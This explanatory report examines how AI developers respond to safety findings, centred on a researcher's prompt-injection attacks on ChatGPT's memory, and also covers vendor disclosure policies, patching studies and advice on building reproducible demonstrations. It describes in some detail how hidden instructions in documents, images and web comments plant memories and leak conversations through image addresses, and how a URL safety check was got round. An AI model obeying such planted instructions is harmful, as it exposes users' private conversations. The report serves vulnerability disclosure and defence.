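# How Demonstrated Harm Changes What AI Developers Do About Safety Findings

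## What counts as a safety finding, a demonstration and a response

A safety finding is a claim, with some evidence, that an AI system does or could do harm. Outside researchers, users, journalists and company staff all produce such findings. The people who can act on them mostly work for the developer, the company that trains the model or runs the product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and argued that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly once people use a system in settings its makers never considered. A finding may take the form of an argument, a measurement, a demonstration or a record of harm already done. How much the form affects the developer's response is hard to judge from any single case.

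### Two reports about ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a stranger could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which had recently gained a feature that stores facts about a user and feeds them into later conversations. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability. In June Rehberger sent a second report. This one showed an attacker using a planted memory to copy everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, in that conversation and all later ones. OpenAI released a partial fix in September. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog, gives the dates:

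| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rehberger reports that attackers can steal chat data through images |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adds a safety check, in the web version of ChatGPT only |
| May 2024 | Rehberger reports planted memories; OpenAI closes the report |
| June 2024 | Rehberger reports the full attack, with a video |
| September 2024 | OpenAI closes the image channel in app version 1.2024.247 |
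| 20 September 2024 | Rehberger presents the attack at a security conference |

Both attacks begin with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document, image or web page and the model follows them when the user asks it to read the material. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, the write-up of the May finding, covers three routes. A Google document that the user had linked to the chat worked, and every bullet point in it became a memory. An uploaded image also worked. Injection through web browsing failed at first, and Rehberger got it to work only some of the time.

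The June attack also needed a way to send data out, and for this Rehberger reused the 2023 finding. Hidden instructions can make ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's words written into the image's web address. When the app fetches the image, the server receives those words. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, OpenAI left this unaddressed for eight months, then added a check called url_safe, in which the app checks with an OpenAI server that an address is safe before loading the image. Because the check ran in the app, each version of ChatGPT needed its own copy, and the macOS app shipped without one.

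The September fix closed the image channel in that app but did not stop web pages or documents from writing to a user's memories. In December 2024 the security company Tenable reported another way to plant and steal memories, through comments on news sites and blogs. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists six requests for a status update, the last in March 2025, and no fix. SecurityWeek later reported that OpenAI had patched some of Tenable's findings while others still worked against GPT-5. One of them used Bing links to get around url_safe. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* confirms that attackers could still write to the memory without the user's consent in 2025.

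Rehberger's public post on the May finding already had working videos, so the case is not simply a description that failed followed by a demonstration that succeeded. The June report showed a consequence that was both more concrete and more serious, since stolen conversations are worse than false notes. We cannot tell from this case alone whether the concreteness or the seriousness moved OpenAI.

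The type of problem also changed. OpenAI's security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes model safety issues unless they have an "additional directly verifiable security impact". Unlike data theft, a false memory arguably has no such impact. This may explain the May closure, but that is only a guess. Rehberger objected that false memories damage the integrity of every later conversation, and he publicly asked to understand the decision. Exposure was also growing. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI extended the memory feature to its free and paying users at the start of September, the same month as the fix.

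### Five forms of evidence

Evidence for a safety finding can be, from least to most concrete, an abstract risk report, a test score, a working demonstration, reproduced misuse or an incident. More concrete evidence does not mean that the harm is more severe.

An **abstract risk report** argues that harm could happen, without a case in which the system does the harmful thing. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling dangerous models after release, gives an invented example. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Customers' automated agents no longer stall, the agents spread, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. A developer can check each step of such an argument, but does not learn from it whether any real model can perform the steps or whether anyone would try. The argument can still be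 right. In December 2023 Rehberger wrote that OpenAI would have to add url_safe to each app separately, and the following year OpenAI released macOS and Android apps without it.

A **test score** records how often a system does something under fixed conditions. For instance, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries could get a prompt injection past major models about half the time. Scores let a developer compare models and see whether a safeguard has improved. They are a weaker guide to what happens outside the test, a mismatch the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evaluation gap". If test questions have leaked into the training data, the score comes out too high. Narrow tasks leave out the complications of real work. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so a score could be too low and a dangerous ability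 could go unnoticed.

A **working demonstration** is a repeatable case in which the real system does the harmful thing under test. Security researchers call it a proof of concept, and Rehberger's June video is one. Demonstrations need not involve a break-in. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, and the model produced a detailed plan and farewell messages. A demonstration establishes that the product can do the harmful thing, and the developer can run it again after a fix. But the person who runs it picks the conditions, so it doesn't establish how often the same thing would happen to other users or whether anyone is exploiting it. For example, Rehberger's memory attack got past the browsing tool with two tricks. One had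 worked two or three times, and Rehberger called the other "flaky".

**Reproduced misuse** is harmful use that has already occurred in the world and that investigators repeat under controlled conditions. Popchanovska and colleagues describe researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts to win favourable reviews from AI systems. An investigator who gave one of those manuscripts to the same model, with and without the hidden text, and got better reviews with it would have reproduced the misuse. This would show that people already attempt this misuse and that it works on the model. It would provide little evidence of how widespread the practice is, and it would not establish the uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools they have.

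An **incident** is an event in which an AI system harmed real people or organisations, or gained unauthorised access to them. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Longpre and colleagues use "incident" more broadly, for any real event that led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. An incident shows that harm can happen, though its cause often stays in dispute. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) recounts that when Tesla was sued over a crash involving its autonomous driving system, it published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. An incident can also be small. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline's direct loss was a US$482 refund.

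### Where a developer can make a fix

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages, and a fix can go in at most of them.

- **Data collection.** Staff gather and filter text, images and other material. Leaving out dangerous material can keep an ability from forming, although Bengio and colleagues note that this seems to work better for complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than for simple ones like writing offensive text.
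- **Pre-training.** The model learns general patterns from that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers try to make later corrections without repeating it.
- **Post-training.** Developers train the model further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications.
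- **System integration.** The developer joins the model to a chat window, web access, memory and filters. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful.
- **Release.** Customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface, or else they download its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.
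- **Monitoring and updates.** After release the developer watches how people use the system and changes the model or the software around it.

The memory attack shows how much the location of a fix matters. OpenAI put url_safe in the app, but Rehberger suggested running such checks on OpenAI's servers, where one change would have protected every version of ChatGPT. He also proposed that ChatGPT stop using its memory tool automatically once outside material had entered a chat, which would have blocked the planted memories. More post-training might have made the model less likely to obey hidden text, but this is the least certain of the three fixes, because Bengio and colleagues found that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on models trained to resist the old ones. They write that developers therefore use safeguards at several stages, so that one may work where another fails.

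### A scale of responses

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the corrections a developer can make after releasing a model into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on permitted uses, and shutdown. Their list dates from September 2023 and applies only to models the developer still controls. It covers only actions on the model, so it leaves out merely admitting a problem and rewriting internal procedures. A scale that includes those two responses has six steps, ordered roughly by how much the developer changes or gives up.

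| Response | What the developer does | Closest group in O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Accepts that the problem exists, or promises to look into it | None |
| Narrow patch | Stops the reported example but not close variants | Capability or feature restriction |
| Retraining or a new classifier | Changes how the model behaves, or adds a filter for a whole class of requests or outputs | Capability or feature restriction |
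| Restriction or withdrawal | Limits who can use the system, how much or for what, or takes it off the market | User, frequency, feature and use restrictions; shutdown |
| Pause | Halts training, a release or a re-release until some condition holds | Shutdown, which includes a moratorium on re-release |
| Change of company rules | Rewrites the policies that govern later cases | None |

Some responses fall below the bottom step. Popchanovska and colleagues compiled their own list of responses by using a language model to extract the actions that followed AI failures from 6,893 news articles. They had to add a category for avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred.

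Public statements are much more common than changes to products. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that AI companies made a statement in 46% of them. Companies changed the system's design in 10%, removed content or recalled a product in 9%, and discontinued a product or feature in 4%. The 46% includes denials and justifications, so it doesn't measure how often companies acknowledged a problem. The data came mainly from public sources, so the study will have missed fixes companies made quietly.

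Whether a response is a narrow patch or a broader fix often becomes clear only later. OpenAI's url_safe check looked like a general barrier to leaks through images. Rehberger tested it on the morning it appeared, using 36 web addresses that each stood for one letter or digit. Nine got through, which was enough to leak short pieces of text one character at a time. Retraining is also limited, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, because training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

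Developers can withdraw a system quickly. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made up false information, after three days. Few other products depended on either system, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw systems that many products depend on. A developer may also pause because of a rule it set earlier, such as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop.

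A change in a company's rules can change which findings it considers. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme, for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a request past safeguards that should stop it, remain excluded. The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent and make it take a harmful action or leak information, if they work at least half the time. Under those terms, the planted memories of May 2024 might have qualified when they came from a linked document, but the version that used browsing probably would not have.

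## What comparisons show about concrete evidence

Researchers have compared how companies responded to hundreds of reports and incidents, but few studies directly compare responses to a demonstration with responses to a written description. The oldest studies cover ordinary software, whose makers have received reports of flaws from outsiders for decades.

### Software flaws and infected websites

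Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured whether software vendors released patches faster once a flaw became public. Their main data came from CERT, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Public disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

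The estimated effect of public disclosure on patching speed depends heavily on how the analyst handles severity. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses data that Arora and colleagues made available on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch than private ones, the reverse of what Arora and colleagues concluded. The blogger explained that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, the blogger concluded that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones.

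That last figure is doubtful. The blogger used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of a patch at any given moment. A positive coefficient in this model normally means an earlier patch, and the average coefficient for private reporting is positive, so privately reported flaws apparently still got patches sooner after the adjustment. The model also fits the data poorly. The estimate by Arora and colleagues is firmer, although it too depends on people's choices about which flaws to publish.

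Both analyses compare public with private flaws, but a flaw can become public with working attack code or with only a two-line description, and the comparison doesn't separate these cases. *Make notifications great again* (Cetin, Ganán and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of a demonstration more directly. The researchers notified operators of nameservers, the machines that hold the official internet addresses of websites, about a vulnerable configuration. Some recipients got a standard written message. Others could also visit a website that demonstrated the weakness on their own server. Notices raised repair rates among the people they reached, but the study found no evidence that adding the demonstration worked better than the written message alone.

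Few recipients used the demonstration website, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether watching a demonstration persuades people. The recipients were also server operators with a faulty configuration to correct, whereas an AI developer may have to retrain a model or redesign a product.

The level of detail in a written notice seems to matter. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent notices about websites that were spreading malicious software. Within a day, 32% of sites in the detailed-notice group were clean, against 13% of those whose owners and hosts got no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with only a minimal description did about as well as no notice. A later randomised experiment, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, also found that detailed reports increased clean-up.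 It found no detectable difference between reports sent by an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation.

Reports that include a demonstration usually also give more detail. The clean-up experiments suggest that some of the benefit people attribute to demonstrations could come from describing precisely what is wrong and where.

### The Gender Shades audit

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (Face++) that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female. They tested the services on photographs of members of parliament. All three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, which is evidence of the kind this report earlier called a test score.

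The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017, without company names in the text, and published them with names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors sent the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across four groups, darker- and lighter-skinned women and men.

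| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points |

At the three companies in the first audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%, much closer to the first three companies' rates in 2017 than to those companies' rates after their updates.

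By then all five companies could have read about the general problem, and Kairos had publicly responded to the audit. Only three had seen an outsider's measurements of their own products, and those three did better. This fits the idea that companies respond more to evidence about their own products than to evidence about the industry, but the three also had advance notice, a story in the *New York Times* and rivals under the same scrutiny. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had engaged with the audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its technology to police, so the comparison group wasn't random either. Without 2017 figures for those two, there is no way to compare how fast each group improved.

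Amazon's later record strengthens the case a little. Amazon released an updated product after Raji and Buolamwini published their results. A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), found that Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which auditors had already publicly tested them. The auditors suggested that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks being tested. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces.

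Even the gender results depended on which answers were counted. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had included only answers in which the system was at least 99% confident.

These results are for products from 2017 and 2018. In June 2020, during large protests for racial equity in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners and legislators had cited Gender Shades by then, but it would be wrong to credit the audit alone, because the protests came between the audit and these decisions.

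### What AI vendors agree to consider

An outsider can present a demonstration to a company only if someone there will receive it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among model providers, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% lacked a channel.

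Eight vendors' policies excluded certain AI problems because they lacked a demonstrable impact, and five because nobody could reproduce them consistently. Nine vendors, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invited AI reports. They also excluded some kinds of problem, but five of them made exceptions for demonstrable harm and four for reports with reproducible results or a strong proof of concept. At these companies, a demonstration could therefore decide whether a report qualified at all, while a written argument about the same problem might never reach the people who would evaluate it.

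Acceptance also depended on the type of problem, so even a perfect demonstration could earn nothing if the policy excluded that problem. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

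Piao and colleagues also compared the dates of policy changes with 320 recorded incidents and with academic papers on AI security, and found that the policies generally came later. Researchers published the first attack for copying a model through its answers in 2016, but no vendor in the sample said it accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did. Together, 2023 and 2024 accounted for 45% of the incidents, 46% of the papers and 70% of the mentions of AI in policies. But the software company Asana invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT made the problem widely known.

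The order of events doesn't establish that incidents caused the changes, since vendors were also releasing many more AI products in those years. Companies may also do things their policies don't mention. The coding company Cursor had no AI terms in its policy but still patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Other vendors may have fixed problems through internal testing or private bounty programmes, which Piao and colleagues could not observe.

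### Responses to recorded AI incidents

Concrete evidence alone does not seem to draw full responses from companies, even when the harm has already happened. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. The database's editors began tagging official responses in 2023 and had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents by March 2025. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 were official responses the company had volunteered. The rest included quotations obtained by journalists and reactions from victims and lawmakers. In the five official responses, the companies said they intended to improve but did not specify what they had learned or would change.

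The five responses are far fewer than the 46% of incidents in which Xiao and colleagues found a company statement, but that figure includes statements of every kind. The tags are also incomplete, and the database over-represents surprising or controversial stories in English, so the five responses are a poor measure of how often companies fix things after an incident.

Incidents in which the same organisation built and ran the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a tagged response, so having an obvious company to blame apparently didn't make a response more likely. Seven of the incidents in which large technology companies harmed their own users had responses. In three, public authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. Most of the other responses were minor, such as an acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature. Richards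 and colleagues also contrast two Microsoft cases. The company published a blog post after the Tay episode, which harmed users, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation.

Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited, with only a handful of cases for each comparison. Still, harm occurred in every case, so something else must explain the differences in response. Who was harmed and whether a regulator could act are both plausible explanations.

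### Other explanations for a faster response

Suppose that developers fix more of the problems that come with a demonstration. This could happen even if demonstrations had no influence on anyone.

Severity is the most obvious reason, apart from the demonstration itself, that demonstrated flaws might be fixed more often. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw is more likely to spend a week building a demonstration of it, and the developer is more likely to fix a dangerous flaw however it learns of it. Ease of repair could have the same effect. A fault that appears every time under known conditions is easy to demonstrate, and often easier to fix than one that appears occasionally for unknown reasons. Some vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues excluded AI problems because they could not patch them.

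A demonstration can make a repair easier by showing engineers which step fails. An analyst who adjusts for how easy the repair turned out to be would wrongly remove that part of the demonstration's benefit. The adjustment should use only what was true before anyone built the demonstration.

Publicity raises a similar difficulty, because a demonstration may lead to a fix by attracting press attention. A video of an attack is easier to report than an argument about one. Zhuang, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, ran a randomised experiment on 1,262 Asian firms whose networks could be sending spam or hosting fake websites that steal passwords. They emailed half of the firms a security report with a ranking against their peers, and put the same information on a public website. These firms cut their outgoing spam compared with the rest,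 but there was no overall effect on fake websites. Because the same firms received the emails and were ranked publicly, the experiment can't separate the effect of telling firms about their security problems from the effect of publicising them.

Legal exposure may matter as well. A demonstration that extracts personal data can put a company at risk under privacy law, while an offensive answer may carry no legal risk. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure, and that they patched flaws that exposed or altered data faster than flaws that put a system out of action. Legal risk alone could therefore speed up a response when the demonstrated harm changes as it did between Rehberger's two reports, from false memories to stolen conversations.

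The last problem is that people often publish nothing when a company ignores their report, which can bias a comparison in either direction. A researcher with a working demonstration has something to publish even if the company never replies, but a researcher with only an argument may give up. Failed arguments then go unrecorded, and arguments look more effective than they are. Researchers may also prefer to write about demonstrations that forced a company to act, which would make demonstrations look more effective than they are. Fixes that companies make without announcing them are also missing from the record. The size of the bias is unknown without a list of every report, including those that got no answer.

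### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how much severity alone could distort a comparison. A developer fixes 35 of the 50 problems reported with a demonstration and 15 of the 50 reported without one.

| | Severe flaws fixed | Mild flaws fixed | All flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a demonstration | 32 of 40 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without a demonstration | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

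The raw difference is 40 percentage points, mostly because severe flaws make up 80% of the reports with a demonstration and only 20% of those without. At the same severity, a demonstration adds 10 points, raising the rate from 70% to 80% for severe flaws and from 20% to 30% for mild ones.

The other 30 points come from the difference in severity between the two groups of reports. Within each group, the developer's fix rate is 50 percentage points higher for severe flaws than for mild ones. The share of severe flaws differs by 60 percentage points between the groups, and 60% of 50 points is 30 points.

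Even the remaining 10 points might be due to chance. Only ten severe reports lacked a demonstration and only ten mild reports had one, so a few different decisions would change the result substantially. A standard 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 12 points in favour of reports without a demonstration to about 32 points in favour of reports with one. The groups could also still differ in ease of repair, publicity and legal exposure.

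Controlling for severity ratings also hides part of a demonstration's effect if the developer's staff rate a flaw as severe because they have watched the demonstration. Someone who has not seen the demonstration should do the rating.

### A trial that would measure the effect

A randomised trial could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would gather findings they could already demonstrate, and independent reviewers would use a written summary of each to rate how severe it was and how hard it would probably be to fix. The researchers would then pair similar findings about the same developer and randomly choose one from each pair to report with the full demonstration. They would report the other with only a written description.

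The written description would need to be as detailed as the demonstration about the fault, its conditions and its consequences. Otherwise the trial would repeat Vasek and Moore's result for detailed notices. The demonstration should also be inside the report, since few recipients in Cetin and colleagues' experiment visited a separate website. Even then, the trial should record whether staff ran it.

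Researchers would log every report in a private register before sending it, so that ignored reports would still count. Nobody would publish anything during the trial, which would keep publicity equal. The main outcome could be whether the problem was gone after 90 days. Testers would check this by trying the original example and close variants of it, without knowing which kind of report the developer had received. Time to a first reply and the type of response would be useful secondary measures.

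Withholding a demonstration could delay a fix, so the trial should leave out any finding that poses an immediate danger. The researchers should also hand over every withheld demonstration after a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Comparing the groups at 30 days would then measure the effect of having a demonstration, and comparing them at 90 days would measure the effect of having it from the start. Senior managers at each developer would agree to take part but would not tell the staff who sort incoming reports which reports belonged to the trial. Zhuang and colleagues offer a partial precedent. They matched firms in pairs, obtained approval from university ethics committees and let firms in the treatment group opt out, which three did.

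The main practical obstacle is the number of reports a trial would need. It would need about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 45% to 55%, the adjusted difference in the invented example. Adjusting for severity in the analysis could reduce this to about 290 per group. If the true effect were 20 percentage points, fewer than 100 per group would be enough. Reports to the same developer also tend to have similar outcomes because the same few people handle them, so a trial at two or three companies would need more reports than estimated here, and its result might not hold at other companies.

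## Preparing a demonstration that a developer can check

A demonstration helps a developer only if the developer's staff can repeat it. Some bounty programmes require this. Anthropic asks for a working proof of concept with every report to its security bounty, and it may close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI systems. Repeating a result is harder with AI than with most ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce a dangerous answer once and a safe one the next time.

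Suppose a tester notices that a chatbot sometimes recommends more than the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, mostly late in long conversations. The tester has a screenshot of one such answer, but the developer could dispute it in several ways.

### The system, the version and the steps

The tester should record exactly which product gave the answer. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a name like Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, and that people use them through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, version, access channel and, because laws differ by place, the user's location. Most of the twelve reporting systems in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. Whether a flaw exists can depend on the channel. For example, Rehberger's image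 leak still worked in ChatGPT's macOS app after OpenAI had added a check to the web version.

The model named on the screen may not be the one that answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sometimes passes a conversation to an older model when a classifier flags it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes asking Fable 5 for research on jailbreaks and getting an answer from Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the switch would attribute the answer to the wrong model.

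If these details are missing, the developer can reply that staff tried the current version and saw nothing, or that the fault lies in another company's product. Users often can't tell when a hosted model changes, so each attempt needs a date and time. If the product shows a session identifier, staff can use it to find the conversation in their logs.

The steps should include every message in order, any uploaded files, the settings and whatever the product remembers about the user. The tester should begin each attempt with memory switched off, or the developer can blame the result on the tester's own history. It also helps to have a colleague follow the steps from a different account before sending the report, since testers tend to leave out steps that have become routine to them.

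### Forty attempts and a comparison

The tester decides in advance to make 40 attempts, each a long conversation about gardening followed by the question about the painkiller. In another 40 attempts, the tester asks the same question at the start of a new conversation. This second set is the comparison condition, which leaves out only the suspected cause.

| Condition | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% interval |
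|---|---|---|---|
| After a long conversation | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| In a new conversation | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |

The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives its two ends as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.30 and n = 40, this comes to 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%.

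The conditions differ by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 41 points. If conversation length had no effect, the 14 harmful answers would split as unevenly as 12 to 2 less than 1% of the time.

Without the comparison, the developer could say that the chatbot gets doses wrong at the same rate in conversations of any length. Engineers would also have less idea where to look. The choice of gardening matters too, because if the long conversations had been about severe pain, the developer could have blamed the subject instead of the length.

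The number of attempts is just as important. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that a report about harmful outputs state how often they appear for relevant prompts. That figure is only meaningful if the tester counts the attempts that produced no harmful output and doesn't keep going until the total looks alarming. The tester should also define a harmful answer before starting, and someone who cannot see which condition an answer came from should grade the answers. Alternating between the two conditions protects the comparison if the developer updates the model partway through.

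A single harmful answer would have shown only that the chatbot can recommend an overdose. The tester could have found such an answer in either condition. Even at a true rate of 5%, 40 attempts produce at least one harmful answer 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A developer therefore can't tell from a screenshot whether the chatbot has a fault in long conversations or makes an occasional error that could occur in a conversation of any length.

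For some findings, one success is enough. If a chatbot shows one user another user's medical records, the breach has happened, and the developer needs to investigate even if no one can reproduce it.

A rate of 30% would also fall below the 50% that OpenAI requires for hijacked agents, as would the whole interval. A tester would need at least 27 successes in 40 attempts to put the whole interval above 50%. The threshold keeps staff from spending time on results they can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who can retry a method with a 30% success rate will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. In the painkiller case, nobody has to retry, because many different users ask the question.

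### The harm, and what to leave out

The report should show a harmful consequence and explain why it is harmful. In the painkiller case, the tester can compare the recommended dose with the maximum on the label. Google likewise asks people who report AI flaws for its bounty to verify the problem themselves and describe a clear threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

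A jailbreak that gets past a block may not demonstrate harm. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A tester who gets an answer to one of the requests in that margin has shown that a filter failed, but perhaps not that the output is dangerous. Someone with the relevant expertise should check that the output works, because otherwise the developer can say that the instructions were wrong.

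A tester who has shown one step of an attack should also claim only that step, because one harmful answer may fall far short of a completed attack. The newsletter mtslive argues in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that careful prompting might get one forbidden answer from Fable 5, but that a 32-step attack on a company network would be much harder to carry out undetected.

The size of a harm can depend on how many people it reaches. Academic researchers pointed out to Longpre and colleagues that flattery or subtle misinformation may look minor in a single conversation but do serious damage across a society. Longpre and colleagues now ask reporters to rate the harm in a single conversation separately from the harm across society.

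Some material should stay out of the written report, including complete instructions for causing serious harm, prompts that reliably produce them and other people's personal data. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. OpenAI avoids exposing real victims by letting testers attack only test accounts they own, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Possessing sexual images of children may be a crime even when they are evidence, so a tester should not collect or attach them and should report them to the authorities that handle such material.

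If the tester withholds too much, the developer can say it has nothing to check. One solution is to put the rate, the type of harm and the session identifiers in the written report, and send the method separately once a suitable person at the developer has agreed to receive it. The developer's staff can then read the harmful text in their own logs, so the tester does not have to copy it.

### What the model adds to existing tools

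When a finding concerns misuse, developers often ask about uplift, meaning how much the AI adds to what a person could already do. Google (2023) excluded from its bounty any harmful use of an AI product that was "already possible with other tools". Its examples were finding a flaw in open-source software that public scanners could also find, and answering a harmful question when the answer was already online. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same exclusion. According to Digital Applied, OpenAI's safety bounty similarly does not count easily searchable information as a safety vulnerability.

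It is fair for a developer to ask whether other widely available models can do the same thing if a safeguard would hinder honest users and barely slow down anyone else. Security staff, for example, use AI models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic therefore tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and is much less concerned about those they can.

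Anthropic applied this test to the report that led to Fable 5's brief withdrawal in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. According to results quoted by mtslive, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest, could produce the same exploit. In late June, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity of the finding as contested.

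This was the right comparison, but the quoted results show only what the other models could do, not how often they did it or how much help they had. Anthropic was in effect relying on single successes. A developer who argues that uplift is zero should meet the standard expected of the tester by running the same task on each tool and reporting the number of attempts and the success rate.

A lack of uplift does not excuse a harm that doesn't depend on giving anyone a new ability. The painkiller user was not trying to misuse the chatbot, so the existence of bad medical advice elsewhere on the internet is no defence. Uplift is also irrelevant when a system leaks private conversations.

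Saying that information is "available elsewhere" can also be an excuse when it means that an expert could eventually assemble it. How much a model adds depends on who is using it. According to mtslive, the most capable cyber models add much more for an amateur than for a government with hundreds of specialists. A tester can therefore name the kind of person who would misuse the system, then compare what that person can do with it to what they can do in the same time with a search engine, public tools or an older model. Developers run larger trials of this kind when deciding whether to release a model.

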